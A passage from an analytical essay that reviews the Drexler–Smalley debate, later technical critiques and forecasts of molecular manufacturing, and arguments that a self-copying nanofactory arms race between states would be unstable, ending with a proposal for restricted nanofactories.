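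Smalley had pictured an assembler with fingers that grip individual atoms. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, he argued, too few of them would fit around the reaction, and an atom would tend to stick to the finger carrying it. He called these the "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" problems. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machine would bring a reactive molecule to the right place, and the molecule's own bonds would hold its atoms together during the reaction, much as they do in an enzyme or a ribosome, the structure in cells that builds proteins.

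Smalley argued that the comparison created a dilemma. If the assembler uses something like an enzyme, it needs water and cannot make silicon, steel, copper or most other materials of modern industry. If it works without water, it relies on chemistry that nobody has described. Drexler chose a dry system, in which conveyors and positioning arms would bring molecules together instead of letting them drift in a solvent. He argued that keeping reactive molecules apart until they were needed would prevent most unwanted reactions. For suitable molecules, he expected about a million operations a second, with the reliability of a computer's switches.

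Smalley accepted that pushing two molecules together would produce a reaction, but he thought it would usually be the wrong one. The atoms have to move along a particular path as their bonds change, and a simple push cannot steer all of them. He suspected that only "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

Smalley overstated the case about water. Chemists had been running some enzymes in organic solvents since the 1980s, and manufacturers grow diamond from hot gas without enzymes. His point that the list of dependable reactions would be short was stronger. He made it in the last of the four letters, so Drexler had no chance to answer it there, but Drexler's earlier case rested on theory and cited no tested examples of mechanosynthesis. For building with diamond, a short list might be enough if it included the right reactions, because diamond repeats one simple pattern of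 carbon bonds. It would be a much bigger problem for a machine meant to make nearly anything.

Phoenix conceded in his 2005 paper that nobody had yet worked out and verified a complete set of reactions for building arbitrary shapes in a vacuum. The Nanofactory Collaboration finished a candidate set in September 2007, after three years of quantum-chemistry calculations. The set has 65 reaction sequences and nine tool tips, and in theory it can make diamond, graphene and the tips themselves. This is the best reply to Smalley so far, but it consists of calculations, and he was asking what happens in a laboratory.

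CRN published its own verdict on the day the letters appeared. In KurzweilAI's *CRN analyzes Drexler-Smalley debate* (2003), Phoenix concluded that Smalley had "failed to show why MNT [molecular nanotechnology] cannot work" in the way Drexler claimed. The following month, the magazine ran responses from eight readers, including Phoenix, as *Drexler and Smalley* (2004). Phoenix was right that Smalley had not proved MNT impossible. But MNT could still have been a decade away, much further off or never achieved, and CRN's case depended on an early date.

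### Surfaces, heat and water

Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield, was a more useful critic because he named the work that could prove him wrong. He did not think advanced nanotechnology was impossible. In *The future of nanotechnology* (2004), The Kurzweil Library's summary of one of his articles, he recommends borrowing parts or design methods from biology, since living cells already cope with the constant jostling and strong surface forces that rigid machines would have to resist. In late 2005 he set out his objections to rigid machines in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, on his blog Soft Machines.

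He first questioned whether the parts would keep their shapes. Designers of molecular gears and bearings assumed that a structure would be stable if every atom had the proper number of bonds and no bond was badly distorted. But real surfaces often rearrange, and some small diamond clusters form an outer layer of graphite-like carbon. A gear at this scale is nearly all surface, so it might change shape too.

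Heat makes every part flex. Drexler calculated that the tip of a positioning arm would wander by less than the width of an atom. Jones accepted this as necessary but doubted it was enough, because the simulations of complete mechanisms held some atoms fixed, while in a real machine the mountings would wobble too. Where he could compare Drexler's estimates of friction with detailed simulations, the estimates were much too low. Machines packed with sliding surfaces and running at high power would heat up, making unstable surfaces more likely to rearrange. Jones also thought Drexler's electric motor was only an outline. It needed very precise gaps between its parts, which thermal motion would disturb.

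Keeping out water and oxygen was a further problem. The factory's interior has to stay almost perfectly clean, since a stray molecule can react with an exposed surface and ruin it, yet the factory must take in raw material and let out products. Drexler had sketched a mill that would admit only chosen molecules, and his supporters pointed to the pumps in cell membranes. Jones answered that those pumps work because they are flexible, and that they make mistakes that a cell can tolerate.

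Phoenix had addressed some of these issues nine months earlier. He considered waste heat "significant but not insurmountable", expected clean, stiff surfaces to slide with very little friction, and noted that a smaller tool leaves a smaller space to keep clean. He had less to offer on thermal noise and surface forces, writing that nobody had yet studied how to design mechanical parts that would work reliably despite them.

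He also had a way round the problem. A machine that builds a chain-like molecule in water, as a ribosome does, does not need to be very stiff, because it has only one place to add the next unit and either adds it or doesn't. Jones and Drexler liked this route too. Drexler hoped to use soft, wet machines to build hard, dry ones later, but Jones could not see how, because the two kinds of machine need incompatible surroundings and follow different design principles. This matters for CRN's argument because the arms race that worried Phoenix and Treder depends on fast factories and strong, light products, which a machine that makes floppy molecules in water would not provide.

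In the comments under his post, Jones imagined refereeing a $50 million proposal to develop the technology. He said he would reject it, award $2 million for preliminary studies and invite the applicants back in two years. He also thought a fifteen-year timeline was "simply not credible", whether or not the technology eventually proved feasible. Treder's near-certain date at the time was fifteen years away.

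### What the National Research Council asked for

Congress had meanwhile asked the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, to review the national nanotechnology programme and consider whether manufacturing by molecular self-assembly was feasible. In February 2005, CRN presented an early version of Phoenix's 2005 paper to the council's review committee at the committee's request. The council published its review as *A Matter of Size* in 2006.

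The committee judged that self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine to place them, could make simple materials and devices. It doubted that self-assembly could make complex objects, since the chance of an error grows with the number of parts. It declined to give a verdict on machines that would do more than self-assembly can. In a passage that the Nanofactory Collaboration quotes at length, the committee found that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or energy efficiency of such systems, and that it knew of no verifiable experiments to support a prediction.

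The error rate shows why this was more than caution. The fabricator in Phoenix's 2003 design study puts up to 1.4 billion atoms into a single block. If each placement goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect block of N atoms is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN).

With one error per trillion placements, 99.9% of the largest blocks are perfect. With one per billion, only about a quarter are, and with one per million, the average block contains 1,400 mistakes. A good design could tolerate some mistakes, but their number matters a great deal, and the committee had no measured value of p.

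The National Research Council committee therefore asked for experiments that would supply "ground truth for abstract models". Christine Peterson, who had co-founded the Foresight Institute with Drexler, welcomed this in *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*. She admitted that some advocates might have wanted more, but thought the report was "quite good compared to previous reports out of DC". The report gave less support to CRN's policy argument. On responsible development, the committee concentrated on environmental, health and safety concerns, and considered it premature and speculative to assess more futuristic topics.

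CRN was more pleased with the study than it should have been. Its December 2007 press release, carried by ScienceBlog, listed the study among four events that had raised the chances of rapid development. The others were a call for proposals from DARPA, the American military research agency, on building tiny structures with probe tips; British grants for research on molecule-building machines; and a technology roadmap. All four involved reviewing, funding or planning research, and nobody had yet made a working fabricator. Two months later Treder wrote that CRN and its allies "apparently have won the argument" about feasibility, although the committee had agreed only that the argument was worth settling by experiment.

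### Phoenix changes his mind

Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, re-examined the subject as a possible source of global catastrophe. Its *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) found no scientific consensus on whether the technology was feasible even in principle. Its staff did not try to settle the technical arguments themselves. They knew of no generally accepted proof or refutation, and none of their interviewees suggested that the Drexler–Smalley letters had decided the question. They noted that the National Research Council committee had found no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but had not considered them a reliable basis for prediction. Britain's Royal Society had been more dismissive and had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible.

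In one of the interviews behind the review, GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), Phoenix described two ways the technology might develop. A secret government project could take as few as ten years, and might give no warning if it avoided hiring famous scientists. Alternatively, hobbyists and academics could develop the tools openly, a piece at a time. He thought a well-planned open effort had a reasonable chance of building objects about a micron across within five years, but would not lead to a nanofactory soon.

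Phoenix now preferred the open route, which would have no military component, give society time to adjust, and make it less likely that one country would gain a decisive lead. The interviewer's notes call this "a reversal from his previous position". The reversal was large, since CRN had favoured a single global programme. It also weakened the case for urgency, because the technology would arrive gradually and in public on the open route.

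Adam Marblestone, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who advised the grant-maker, doubted that secret development would work. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Adam Marblestone on August 27, 2014* (2014), he pointed out that no government was known to treat molecular manufacturing as a priority. Outsiders might notice gaps in chemical shipments, budgets and researchers' time. A closed project would also miss lucky discoveries such as DNA origami, a method of folding DNA into chosen shapes, which had sped up the field. He thought the basic idea was compatible with physics and that nobody had disproved it, but he considered it extremely unlikely that grey goo or international instability from molecular manufacturing would arise within ten years. Neither had occurred when that period ended in August 2024.

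Phoenix and Jones disagreed about why progress had been so slow. Phoenix blamed scepticism, and leaders in nanotechnology who feared that talk of danger would cost them their funding. Jones, in GiveWell's *A conversation with Richard Jones on September 30, 2014* (2014), thought the science was simply hard. He estimated that funders had spent around £1 billion on scanning tunnelling microscopy, a tool for placing atoms directly, and said that interest in one prominent line of atom-moving research had faded when the hoped-for advances did not come. Both could be partly right. General work on microscopes is different from a programme to build a fabricator, on which Phoenix estimated spending at about $1 million a year. But £1 billion of work on the main instrument did not reveal an easy way forward, which gives Jones's view some support.

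### Still waiting for the first step

Manipulating single atoms was never the obstacle. In 2005 Phoenix reported that researchers had already removed and replaced individual silicon atoms using only mechanical force, and that a machine made of DNA could be set to assemble different DNA strands. He thought the first of his three milestones, digital control of precise molecular assembly, was almost within reach. Since then, quantum computing researchers have used probe microscopes to build devices by positioning phosphorus atoms in silicon with near-atomic precision. These devices are useful in the laboratory, but they don't build more devices, so they don't by themselves bring the self-copying stage any closer.

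The diamond route has moved very slowly. The Nanofactory Collaboration obtained about $3 million for experiments, begun in October 2008, in which a British team would try to make the first tool tips from the calculated reactions. In 2026 the Collaboration still listed the first controlled demonstration of diamond mechanosynthesis as its initial practical goal. Parts of its account are old, including a count of participants from 2010, but somebody has since added the 2025 plan for reaching a nanofactory and would presumably have added a successful experiment too. Unless a secret project has built one, no fabricator exists, let alone a factory that copies itself.

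### What the missed dates refute

The missed dates count heavily against CRN's judgement of how hard the problem was. Treder called two dates almost certain, and both were wrong. The later forecast was a revision of the earlier one, so the errors are not fully independent, but the revision came after five years of watching the field and was still too optimistic.

Phoenix's 2002 essay offers the best defence of the missed dates. He had made the early dates depend on a project costing billions of dollars, and nobody is known to have started one, so the misses do not show that such a project would have failed. This defence does not apply to Treder's forecasts, which had no funding condition, or to CRN's claim that cheaper tools would make success almost automatic, which has not come true in more than twenty years. Phoenix's thirty-year limit rests on the same idea about cheaper tools. Less than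 six years remain, and building an assembler still does not seem close to being a feasible PhD project.

The delay in developing nanofactories does not show that they are impossible, and the objections from Smalley and Jones have not proved it either. CRN's claim that a sudden race over nanofactories would be unstable cannot yet be confirmed or refuted, because no state has one. The lack of a test is not evidence for the claim, and the slow, public development that Marblestone expected would make it harder to argue that a race would be sudden.

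One of Jones's objections does concern the arms race. He doubted that nanofactories would make weapons cheaply, because the price would have to cover the enormous cost of developing the factories as well as the materials. This is a sensible point about a company with investors to repay, but a government that had already spent the money would weigh only the cost of the next weapon against the disadvantage of going without it.

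## Why a nanofactory arms race was expected to be unstable

The argument that such a race would be unstable is older than CRN. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Mark Gubrud (1997) asked what would happen if two roughly equal powers could both build weapons with machines that copy themselves. American military planners at the time expected better technology to win their wars, as it had in Kuwait in 1991. Gubrud thought Kuwait was a poor guide because Iraq had older equipment, smaller numbers and no allies.

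Gubrud thought that a confrontation between rivals with self-copying factories would fail two tests of stability, which he borrowed from Cold War strategists. A confrontation has arms-race stability if neither rival gains much by speeding up its build-up, because the other can match any extra effort and a slight lead hardly changes the balance of power. It has crisis stability if neither gains much by striking first, or by mobilising or seizing territory early. A confrontation can pass one test and fail the other. For example, the superpowers kept adding nuclear weapons for decades, but once both had missiles hidden in submarines, neither could expect to win by attacking first.

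### What a late start costs

A race could begin even if nobody wanted one. A state that can multiply its arsenal at almost no cost has to choose not to, and Gubrud doubted that any state would hold back for long. One country would strengthen its forces a little, its neighbours would notice and do the same, and soon they would all be doubling their arsenals again and again.

Gubrud supposed that the basic machines might copy themselves in as little as fifteen minutes and use up the available material and energy within hours. They would then build a second set of machines to make the weapons, and the whole build-up might take a day. He allowed that early systems would probably be slower and need special facilities. But as long as production grew by copying, each generation of machines that a country missed would roughly halve its forces relative to its rival's.

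The arithmetic is simple. Suppose both sides start with one factory, every factory keeps copying itself, and T is the doubling time. After a time t the leader has 2^(t/T) factories. A rival who started later by a delay d has 2^((t − d)/T). The leader's advantage is therefore

2^(t/T) ÷ 2^((t − d)/T) = 2^(d/T).

The time t cancels out, so the ratio stays the same as long as both sides keep doubling. The table gives the leader's advantage for several delays.

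| Doubling time | One hour late | One day late | One week late | 30 days late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 to 1 | resources run out first | resources run out first | resources run out first |
| 12 hours | 1.06 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 16,384 to 1 | resources run out first |
| 24 hours | 1.03 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 128 to 1 | resources run out first |
| 1 week | 1.004 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
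| 6 weeks | 1.0007 to 1 | 1.02 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |

If a nanofactory could copy itself in fifteen minutes, as Gubrud supposed, a rival government would have to respond within the hour, which in practice means handing the decision to a machine. If copying took twelve hours, the slower end of Phoenix's range, an hour's delay would make almost no difference, but a week's delay would still make an enormous one. An intelligence agency and a cabinet could easily need a week to notice a build-up, argue about it and order a reply. The build-up might also be hard to notice before then, since by the end of that week the leader's copying would be using about as much electricity as one large power station produces.

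Stability depends on how many times the factories double before a government reacts. If Phoenix's estimate of the copying time was too optimistic by a factor of about 100, copying takes around six weeks, and a country that waits a whole month is outnumbered 1.6 to 1. Rivals have lived with gaps of that size for long periods. Instability is virtually guaranteed, as Gubrud claimed, only if the factories double much faster than governments can respond.

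The formula assumes that both sides begin with the same number of factories, so a country can also protect itself against a late start by keeping factories in storage. If it has sixteen stored and the leader begins with one, it can make up for four lost generations. Sixteen of Phoenix's tabletop machines would fit in a garage. But the leader can store factories too, which gives each side a reason to build a larger stockpile than the other.

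Differences in speed are harder to guard against. If one side's factories double every ten hours and the other's every twelve, and both start together, the faster side is ahead by 4 to 1 after five days and 16 to 1 after ten. Outsiders would struggle to detect such a difference in advance. Gubrud thought it unrealistic to assume that the two sides' technology would match exactly, and on these figures a small difference in copying speed soon matters more than a day's delay.

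### A lead that expires

No country can keep doubling its number of factories for long. Suppose the number doubles every fifteen minutes, the rival starts an hour late, and each side has enough material and energy for about a million factories.

| Time since the leader started | Leader's factories | Rival's factories | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 65,536 | 4,096 | 16 to 1 |
| 5 hours | 1,048,576 | 65,536 | 16 to 1 |
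| 5 hours 15 minutes | 1,048,576 | 131,072 | 8 to 1 |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 1,048,576 | 262,144 | 4 to 1 |
| 5 hours 45 minutes | 1,048,576 | 524,288 | 2 to 1 |
| 6 hours | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 1 to 1 |

Once the leader reaches its limit, its advantage halves with every doubling time until the rival reaches its own limit. From then on, the ratio of factories equals the ratio of resources. If the rival has three times the leader's resources, it ends up with three times as many factories.

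Stocks of weapons even out more slowly because they accumulate from the day production starts. If two sides with equal numbers of factories switch them to weapons one day apart, the side that starts first has twice as many weapons as its rival after its second day of production, and about 3% more after its thirtieth. Nearly all of the danger from a short head start therefore comes in the first few days.

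A temporary lead is dangerous because the country that holds it knows it will end. Gubrud described a country with poorer technology or fewer resources that starts building early and in secret. Once its enemies find out, it may feel it has to use its advantage before losing it. An established power that sees a smaller competitor catching up fast has a similar motive to attack. Gubrud thought odds of only a few to one might be enough to make a surprise attack look safe.

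### Strike times at sea and in orbit

Gubrud expected the race to continue after both sides had used up the material they had at home. They would improve their weapons and look for more in places that nobody owns, mainly the oceans and space. His clearest case for a first strike concerns these places.

During the Cold War each superpower could hide missile submarines in the ocean, so neither could hope to destroy all of the other's weapons at once. Gubrud thought mass-produced miniature sensors would make this impossible, since nothing as large as a submarine could hide among them. The same build-up would fill the water with small armed machines from both sides, mixed together. An attacker could send all of its machines an encrypted order to fire at a set moment, and they would need only accurate clocks to fire together. The victim could program its machines to fire back as soon as any of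 them detected an attack, but the alarm could not travel faster than light, and relaying it would add further delay. The delay would be much longer under water, because radio waves hardly penetrate seawater and sound takes about eleven minutes to travel 1,000 kilometres.

He also expected attacks to take less time to reach their targets as the forces grew, because the nearest enemies would be closer together. This is right, but a large drop requires a very large build-up. The oceans hold about 1.3 billion cubic kilometres of water. A million machines spread evenly through them would be roughly 11 kilometres apart, and a weapon as fast as a modern torpedo, at 25 metres a second, would take more than seven minutes to cross the gap. Making the gap ten times smaller takes a thousand times as many machines. A trillion machines would be about 110 metres apart, which the same weapon could cross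 in under five seconds. If each machine weighed a gram, the total would be a million tonnes. At Phoenix's 250 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, building them would take the whole output of a thousand large power stations for ten days.

Jürgen Altmann, a German physicist who works on disarmament, points out in *Military Nanotechnology* (2006) that small systems have limited speed and range and can carry only a small payload. One-gram machines would therefore not move like torpedoes. Destroying a ship or a bunker would still take tens or hundreds of kilograms of explosive, which something fairly large would have to carry. Small machines might clog, jam or blind larger ones, which would be a serious threat but probably would not take effect everywhere within seconds.

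Gubrud expected strike times to be shortest in orbit, because beam weapons work at or near the speed of light. His argument about striking first is strong there, since satellites are fragile and can't be hidden. His argument about rapid growth is weaker, because sunlight is the only resource freely available in orbit. According to Altmann, machines could therefore copy themselves there only by dismantling other satellites or by using material from the Moon or asteroids. A country that wanted a large fleet in orbit soon would have to launch most of it from the ground, and other countries can see launches.

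Land borders would be somewhat safer. Forces massed along them could hit hard within minutes, but Gubrud accepted that the warning time would not keep falling towards zero as their numbers grew. Territory also protects factories, and fast copying helps the victim of an attack as well as the attacker. If one factory in sixteen survives, four doublings replace the rest, which takes an hour at Gubrud's speed, or two days if each doubling takes twelve hours. An attacker who wins at sea would therefore still have to destroy nearly all of the enemy's factories at home, or keep attacking to stop them recovering. Gubrud considered that commanders might confine a war to the contested zones, but he thought that in such a tense confrontation "a war would find a way to start itself."

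Gubrud's historical example, the nuclear arms race, suggests that the first years would be the most dangerous. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and thirteen years later the Cuban Missile Crisis brought the superpowers close to nuclear war. By then, long-range missiles had cut the warning time for an attack to minutes, and American plans still depended on being ready to strike first. The danger eased once both governments accepted that neither could win. Gubrud feared that with nanofactories, military revolutions would follow one another too quickly for governments to make this kind of adjustment, and he thought that advanced artificial intelligence alone could cause much the same problem.

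### What CRN added

CRN's founders wrote less about fleets than about how much rivals would know about each other and how many rivals there would be. In April 2003 they published a list of eleven risks. One, according to KurzweilAI's *Dealing with future nanotech dangers* (2003), was that two competing nations might enter "a disruptive and unstable arms race." Three years later they told Cascio that, for several reasons, a nanofactory race looked less stable than the nuclear one had been. They did not list the reasons there, but Treder's *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* (2005) had given most of them.

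The reason he stressed most was that nobody would be able to estimate an enemy's strength. Nuclear weapons take large research and industrial programmes, which other countries can track. With nanofactories, a state could approve a design and produce the weapon in vast numbers overnight, so counting its present weapons would be little help in predicting what it might have next month. Phoenix had written in *Molecular Manufacturing* that faster weapons development would leave less opportunity for surveillance and more uncertainty about what an enemy could do in future.

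This is only partly true, because production needs power. At Phoenix's rate of nearly 100 tonnes of products a day per gigawatt, a government that knows roughly how much electricity its rival can spare can estimate the rival's maximum output. Moving the factories off the public grid would not hide much, since satellites can see several square miles of solar collectors. The government would find it far harder to learn what the weapons could do, since the same factory makes harmless goods and weapons from different design files, and that uncertainty alone would be a serious problem.

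Treder admitted that uncertainty might make leaders more careful, but thought it could equally tempt them to attack, to stop a rival from getting nanofactories at all. The Cold War offers some evidence that poor information can worsen an arms race without setting off a war. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, when it had very few. The mistake helped to drive an American build-up, but no American president ordered an attack because of it. However, the United States had years rather than days to correct the error.

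Fast design would add to the confusion. Treder expected cheap prototypes to let engineers improve weapons quickly, and Phoenix, in *Molecular Manufacturing*, asked readers to imagine a million unmanned aircraft that could navigate and recognise targets by themselves. An advantage in weapons might last only until the other side's next design. But fast design could also discourage an attack. A first strike has to work almost perfectly, and generals would have little reason to expect that of week-old weapons they had never used on that scale.

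Treder also expected many more countries to have nanofactories than have nuclear weapons, unless somebody contained the technology. The nine countries with nuclear weapons today form 36 pairs of possible enemies. Forty countries with nanofactories would form 780. Most of those pairs would be friendly or indifferent, but a country that arms against one neighbour often frightens another, and the formula for late starts applies to every country that feels threatened.

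Some nanofactory owners might not be countries. Treder warned of repeated coups, civil wars, states that break up into "hostile, unpredictable, immensely powerful tribes", and terrorists who work across borders. Deterrence requires that the victim can identify the attacker and that the attacker has something to lose, and groups like these may have no territory to threaten. This worry is serious but separate from that of an unstable race between states, and it depends on how easily a group could buy, steal or smuggle a nanofactory.

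### One owner or several

CRN also worried about nanofactories having only one owner. Its founders told Cascio that a medium-sized or larger nation that alone had the technology would be a superpower, and would probably become the only one if it were ruthless enough. According to *Nano-tech*, Admiral David Jeremiah, a former vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, had made a similar point earlier, telling a Foresight Institute conference in 1995 that military uses of molecular manufacturing had "even greater potential than nuclear weapons" to change the world balance of power.

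Treder (2006) wrote in *Nano-Guns, Nano-Germs, and Nano-Steel* that if both sides had nanofactories, a large war could last a relatively long time and kill billions of people. If only one side had them, the war might end very quickly and leave the winner in total command of the world. But in *Molecular Manufacturing*, Phoenix expected a first strike to lead either to global domination, with harsh measures to deny everyone else the technology, or to a series of increasingly destructive wars. He thought that once weapons or the machines that make them had spread, preventing guerrillas from using them would require continuous surveillance of entire populations or a search of "literally every cubic millimeter."

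States would race because each would fear that someone else might become the sole owner of nanofactories. But the founders exaggerated how quickly a sole owner could act. They told Cascio that one nanofactory could become thousands in a day or less. That would require the number of factories to double in under two and a half hours, but Phoenix had estimated in his design study that a factory would take nine to twelve hours to copy itself. At that speed, one factory would become between four and six in a day. Reaching a thousand would take four or five days, which is still fast but would give a rival some time to respond.

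Gubrud doubted that any state would get far enough ahead to dominate. He thought the cost of reaching molecular manufacturing early would rise steeply with each year gained, so even a crash programme would give a state a lead of at most a few years. Several countries had similar industrial technology and their governments would hurry to catch up, so he expected them to develop the machines at about the same time. He also doubted that politicians would dare to attack a large nuclear arsenal, or that a democracy's leaders would start a war against a major power without immediate provocation.

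The one comparable case supports him. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to disarm the Soviet Union. The comparison is imperfect because the American stockpile was small then, and the owner of a nanofactory might not face that limit. The case still shows that a state can have a temporary monopoly on a decisive weapon, know that the monopoly will end, and not attack.

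Gubrud did not think these doubts made the race any less likely. Governments cannot rule out a rival gaining a decisive lead, and he considered their fear of this the most compelling reason to expect an arms race. Unlike CRN's warning about domination, his argument does not depend on nanofactories having a sole owner.

### Would trade stop keeping the peace?

Treder believed that two things had prevented a third world war: mutually assured destruction, under which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked, and nations' dependence on trade with each other. He expected nanofactories to undermine both.

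He argued that a country able to make its own goods from local materials, without foreign oil, would have less to lose from a quarrel with its suppliers and customers. He pointed out that China relied on more than $40 billion a year of foreign investment, and thought that economic turmoil there could lead to violence if the money for its exports stopped. Gubrud had made a similar argument about trade in 1997. He added that trade would decline just as the same technology made it practical to build and mine in the oceans, in space and in Antarctica, which would give countries new territory to fight over.

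The argument about trade is the weakest part of the case for instability. Trade has not reliably prevented war, since the great powers of Europe were trading heavily with each other when they went to war in 1914. Trade would probably not collapse either. By CRN's own figures, nanofactories would hardly undercut the price of cheap everyday goods, and the founders expected nanofactory-made food to come late. Designs would still have value, and people can sell them across borders as easily as goods. Treder also said little about how self-sufficiency could reduce conflict. Countries have fought over oil and other resources, and a country that can do without them has fewer reasons to fight.

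### The staying power of nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons would already be in place when the first nanofactory started work. To deter a rival, a country with a nuclear arsenal only has to make sure that enough of its warheads would survive an attack and reach their targets, so it does not have to match the rival's drones.

Gubrud described several ways in which nanofactories might prevent this, and Altmann later set them out as four possible developments:

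- swarms of tiny robots disable bombers, land-based missiles and command systems;
- huge numbers of sensors in the oceans find the missile submarines, which other machines then attack, perhaps by blocking the missile hatches;
- large numbers of interceptors shoot down many of the missiles that remain;
- deep shelters, with transport to reach them quickly, protect much of the population.

Altmann doubted that the interceptors and shelters would work. The robots and sensors are more worrying, because a country might not find out that its weapons were useless until it tried to fire them.

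Even so, the attacker needs almost complete success. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads, a surprise attack disables 99% of them, and interceptors stop 90% of the rest. One warhead still gets through. If the country has 10,000 warheads, ten get through, so it can answer better defences by building more weapons. Gubrud thought larger nuclear powers could reach tens of thousands of warheads within a decade or so with ordinary technology, and that nanofactories could push the number into the millions. He also expected radiation to be particularly damaging to nanomachines.

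He still concluded that deterrence would become "obsolete", which goes further than his own analysis. Earlier in the paper he wrote that large numbers of nuclear weapons ought to be enough to deter any attack that might provoke their use, and that they would remain a powerful deterrent until nanomachines were highly refined. His evidence better supports the conclusion that nuclear deterrence would probably outlast the first nanofactories, but that states would try to escape it and others would respond by building more warheads and hiding them better. That arms race would be unstable even if no one had a good reason to strike first. The chance of war by mistake would also rise, because a government that suspects sabotage of its missiles has a motive to use them early.

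### Altmann's slower timetable

Altmann agreed with Gubrud that molecular manufacturing would strongly destabilise relations between potential enemies. He found no sign that defence would have the advantage over attack. He credited Gubrud with identifying a new kind of instability, "early advantage instability", in which the date a country starts its build-up can decide the outcome.

Altmann was also more worried about false alarms. If one self-copying machine can become billions, a government that thinks it has detected one has reason to respond on a large scale, even though it may be wrong. A rival that detects the response may respond in turn. He thought allies might distrust each other as well, because even a friendly country with a short lead could become much stronger very quickly.

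His main disagreement was about timing. He did not find a build-up within hours or days plausible when the technology was new, because engineers would have to find and remove mistakes one at a time, as programmers do with software. He thought it was conceivable once the machines were in wide use, although only products made from common light elements could rely on local supplies, and anything made of steel, aluminium or copper would still need deliveries of those metals. He allowed that a government that concentrated on military production might manage fast growth in some kinds of weapons early on.

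This timetable makes Gubrud's worst case less likely. If copying is slow at first, several countries could have nanofactories before any of them could double its forces overnight. They would then have time to learn what the machines can do and to agree on limits, though they might waste it, as the nuclear powers largely did before 1962.

Altmann's agreement with Gubrud adds less support than it seems to. His pages on molecular manufacturing cite Gubrud's paper repeatedly, and he thanks Gubrud for comments on parts of the text. He also called this discussion speculative and assumed in it that all the ideas linked to molecular manufacturing had come true, including artificial intelligence beyond the human level. Under that assumption, he wrote, self-copying military production would create "nightmares in most of the criteria" he used to judge new weapons. He took no position on how likely the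 assumption was to come true.

Treder reviewed Altmann's book for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In the passage reprinted in the Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he praised the book's research and presented it as a warning of a new arms race. The book does give that warning, but it is mostly about nearer prospects. Altmann's most urgent proposals were for limits on technologies such as tiny battlefield sensors, very small missiles, armed autonomous vehicles and miniature robots, none of which needs a nanofactory.

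### A more hopeful assessment

Umbrello and Baum (2018) reached a different conclusion in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, written for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a research group. They tried to judge whether molecular manufacturing would do society more good than harm. They found its military effects hard to quantify and thought the benefits and harms might cancel out, but tentatively expected a net benefit.

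Umbrello and Baum questioned whether there would be a race. They noted that of about 200 countries, only ten have ever built nuclear weapons, and only two of those competed without any clear limit. They added that no comparable races had occurred with chemical or biological weapons. The nuclear example is less reassuring than it looks, because bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Nanofactories would mostly use carbon and hydrogen, which are plentiful, so materials would be less of an obstacle to a race. The claim about chemical weapons is also doubtful, since the United States and the Soviet Union each built up tens of thousands of tonnes of them. But Umbrello and Baum are right that countries often improve their weapons without going to war.

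Most states have been moving towards precise weapons of limited power, which destroy a target and leave its surroundings mostly intact. Umbrello and Baum expected states to use molecular manufacturing mainly for these. If precise weapons became cheap, the United States and Russia might feel able to give up nuclear ones. That would reduce or eliminate the risk of a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. Umbrello and Baum thought this benefit could be as large as the help the technology might give against climate change.

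Gubrud counted similar weapons as a danger. A cheap, accurate missile can replace a nuclear warhead in some roles, but it can also destroy the other side's nuclear missiles before they leave the ground. A country that fears this has a reason to keep its warheads, add to them or put them on higher alert. Cheap, precise weapons would help disarmament only if both sides believed that their remaining forces were safe, and Umbrello and Baum do not explain how they would come to believe this. They acknowledge that governments are more likely to use precise weapons than nuclear ones. Their discussion of arms races also omits doubling times and the disadvantage of starting late, so it does not answer the central part of Gubrud's argument.

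Umbrello and Baum worried most about harm from "rogue actors", by which they meant terrorist groups and states such as North Korea. Molecular manufacturing could give such actors powerful arsenals that are small and easy to hide. Umbrello and Baum expected better sensors to expose many of these arsenals, and believed that few groups want to cause destruction on a global scale. Their optimistic conclusion depends on both judgements. Removing the danger with sensors would be hard, because finding a hidden stock of weapons is not enough if the owner still has one working nanofactory somewhere else.

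## The restricted nanofactory: limits built into the machine

A government would have less to search for if ordinary people's nanofactories could not make weapons. Phoenix and Treder proposed such a machine in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, which CRN published in January 2003 and revised that December. Their restricted nanofactory would build only designs that a central authority had approved and signed. It might be the size of a microwave oven, and they thought children could safely use it to invent robots.

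### Regulating the factory and its products separately

In *Forward to the Future* (2002), the American law professor Glenn Harlan Reynolds described regulators' choices as a range from relinquishment to no restriction at all. Looser rules let more people make weapons, while tighter rules give more people a reason to develop the technology in secret.

Phoenix and Treder argued that this line confuses the question of who may own a nanofactory with the question of what it may build. Most products cannot manufacture anything. A car built by a nanofactory could not turn into grey goo any more than a steel car could, so regulators could judge it as they judge cars now. A nanofactory is different because it can make whatever its instructions describe, including weapons and other nanofactories. If strict limits inside the machine prevented that, almost anyone could be allowed to own one.

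Some products, most obviously weapons, would still need special rules. So would very small devices, which could spy on people undetected or get lost and pile up as litter. The worst product would be one capable of general molecular manufacturing, since it would amount to an unregulated nanofactory, "horrifyingly dangerous in the wrong hands".

Separating ownership of a nanofactory from control over what it can make is the best idea in the paper, because many people could then own one without having access to weapons. But the authority still has to trade off access against safety when it decides which designs to approve. Each refusal gives somebody a reason to want an unrestricted machine, and the founders acknowledged that too many refusals would create a black market.

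### From a design to a finished product

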